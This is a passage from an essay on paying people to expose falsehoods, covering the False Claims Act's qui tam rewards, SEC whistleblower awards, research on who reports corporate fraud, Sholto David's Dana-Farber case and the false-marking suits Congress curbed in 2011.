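It would also hurt people with true things to say. A freelance reporter might not have $8,570, and a person accusing a powerful employer might have the money but fear a hostile jury. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a bond may mean only that the speaker can't yet prove the claim. A scheme that began as a voluntary promise would then determine who gets heard, a power its inventors wanted to keep from governments and platforms. It seems better to begin with the milder version, in which a warrant earns a modest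 boost and everything else circulates as before, although this would not affect most of Storm-1516's audience.

### Rewards that the law already pays

Whistleblower awards don't depend on the liar's consent. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 against suppliers who were cheating the Union army. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it, in what lawyers call a qui tam suit. These suits descend from an old English practice in which an informer sued for the monarch and, as *False Marking Gold Rush* explains, kept a bounty from what the Crown recovered. Under the Act, a defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. The informer receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government joins the case, and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't.

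A newer programme, created by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, covers securities fraud. Anyone whose original information leads the SEC to impose sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. In 2023 the agency awarded one person $279 million.

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied the effect of such payments in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC only 7 per cent.

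Employees came forward far more often where they could be paid for it. They exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where qui tam suits are available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14 per cent in industries without such suits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, and perhaps nurses notice false billing more easily than clerks notice false accounts. But the gap is wide, and the three economists found no sign that the money had brought more frivolous accusations.

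Whistleblower awards have to be large because employees lose so much by reporting fraud. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result. If exposing a fraud costs an employee $1.5 million in lost earnings and the chance of success is one in four, the award has to exceed $6 million before coming forward pays. For a 20 per cent share to reach that amount, the government has to recover more than $30 million. Exposing smaller frauds still depends on employees who come forward at a loss.

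### Sholto David and Dana-Farber

It is hard to earn anything by correcting scientific papers. Said (2024), in *Bounty hunters for science*, notes that readers and reviewers have little incentive to check whether researchers followed the plans they registered in advance, and proposes that philanthropists pay $200 to $500 for each influential paper found to have departed from its plan. Sholto David, a biologist in Wales, spent years looking for manipulated images in papers, mostly without pay. Software that finds duplicated images kept his c low, but his k was close to zero.

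In January 2024 David published a blog post about images in papers by senior researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Some images appeared more than once, as if they showed different experiments. The institute soon said it was seeking to retract six papers and correct 31 others. David also filed a qui tam suit, because National Institutes of Health grants had paid for some of the research. In December 2025 Dana-Farber agreed to pay the government $15 million to settle, and David's share was 17.5 per cent, or about $2.6 million.

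The False Claims Act could pay David because the false images had helped to obtain and spend public money. The government was an identifiable victim, the grant records showed how much it had lost, and the institute still existed and could repay it. In the profit test, the law turned part of G into cash and gave David a fixed share. The Act also limits free riding by generally barring suits over allegations that are already public, unless the person suing was the original source. The same images in a self-funded paper would have misled just as many scientists, but David would have earned nothing under the Act.

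Congress once let informers collect rewards even when nobody had lost money, but later ended the practice. An old patent law let anyone sue a company that marked its goods with a false patent number and keep half of a fine of up to $500. In 2009 a court ruled that the fine applied to each article. One man had already sued, in a separate case, over more than 21 billion cup lids, and after the ruling others began searching shops for expired patent numbers. Hundreds of suits followed, mostly about markings that had hurt no one, and in 2011 Congress restricted such suits to the government and to competitors who could show an injury.

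Most falsehoods that spread online resemble the tap-water rumour more than Dana-Farber's grants. The residents of the invented town lost $5 million buying bottled water from shops that had done nothing wrong, and the people who spread the rumour got none of the money. A court would therefore have nothing to recover and share with the person who tested the water. If a bottled-water company had started the rumour, the residents would have somebody to sue, and a lawyer might pay for the test in return for a share of the damages.
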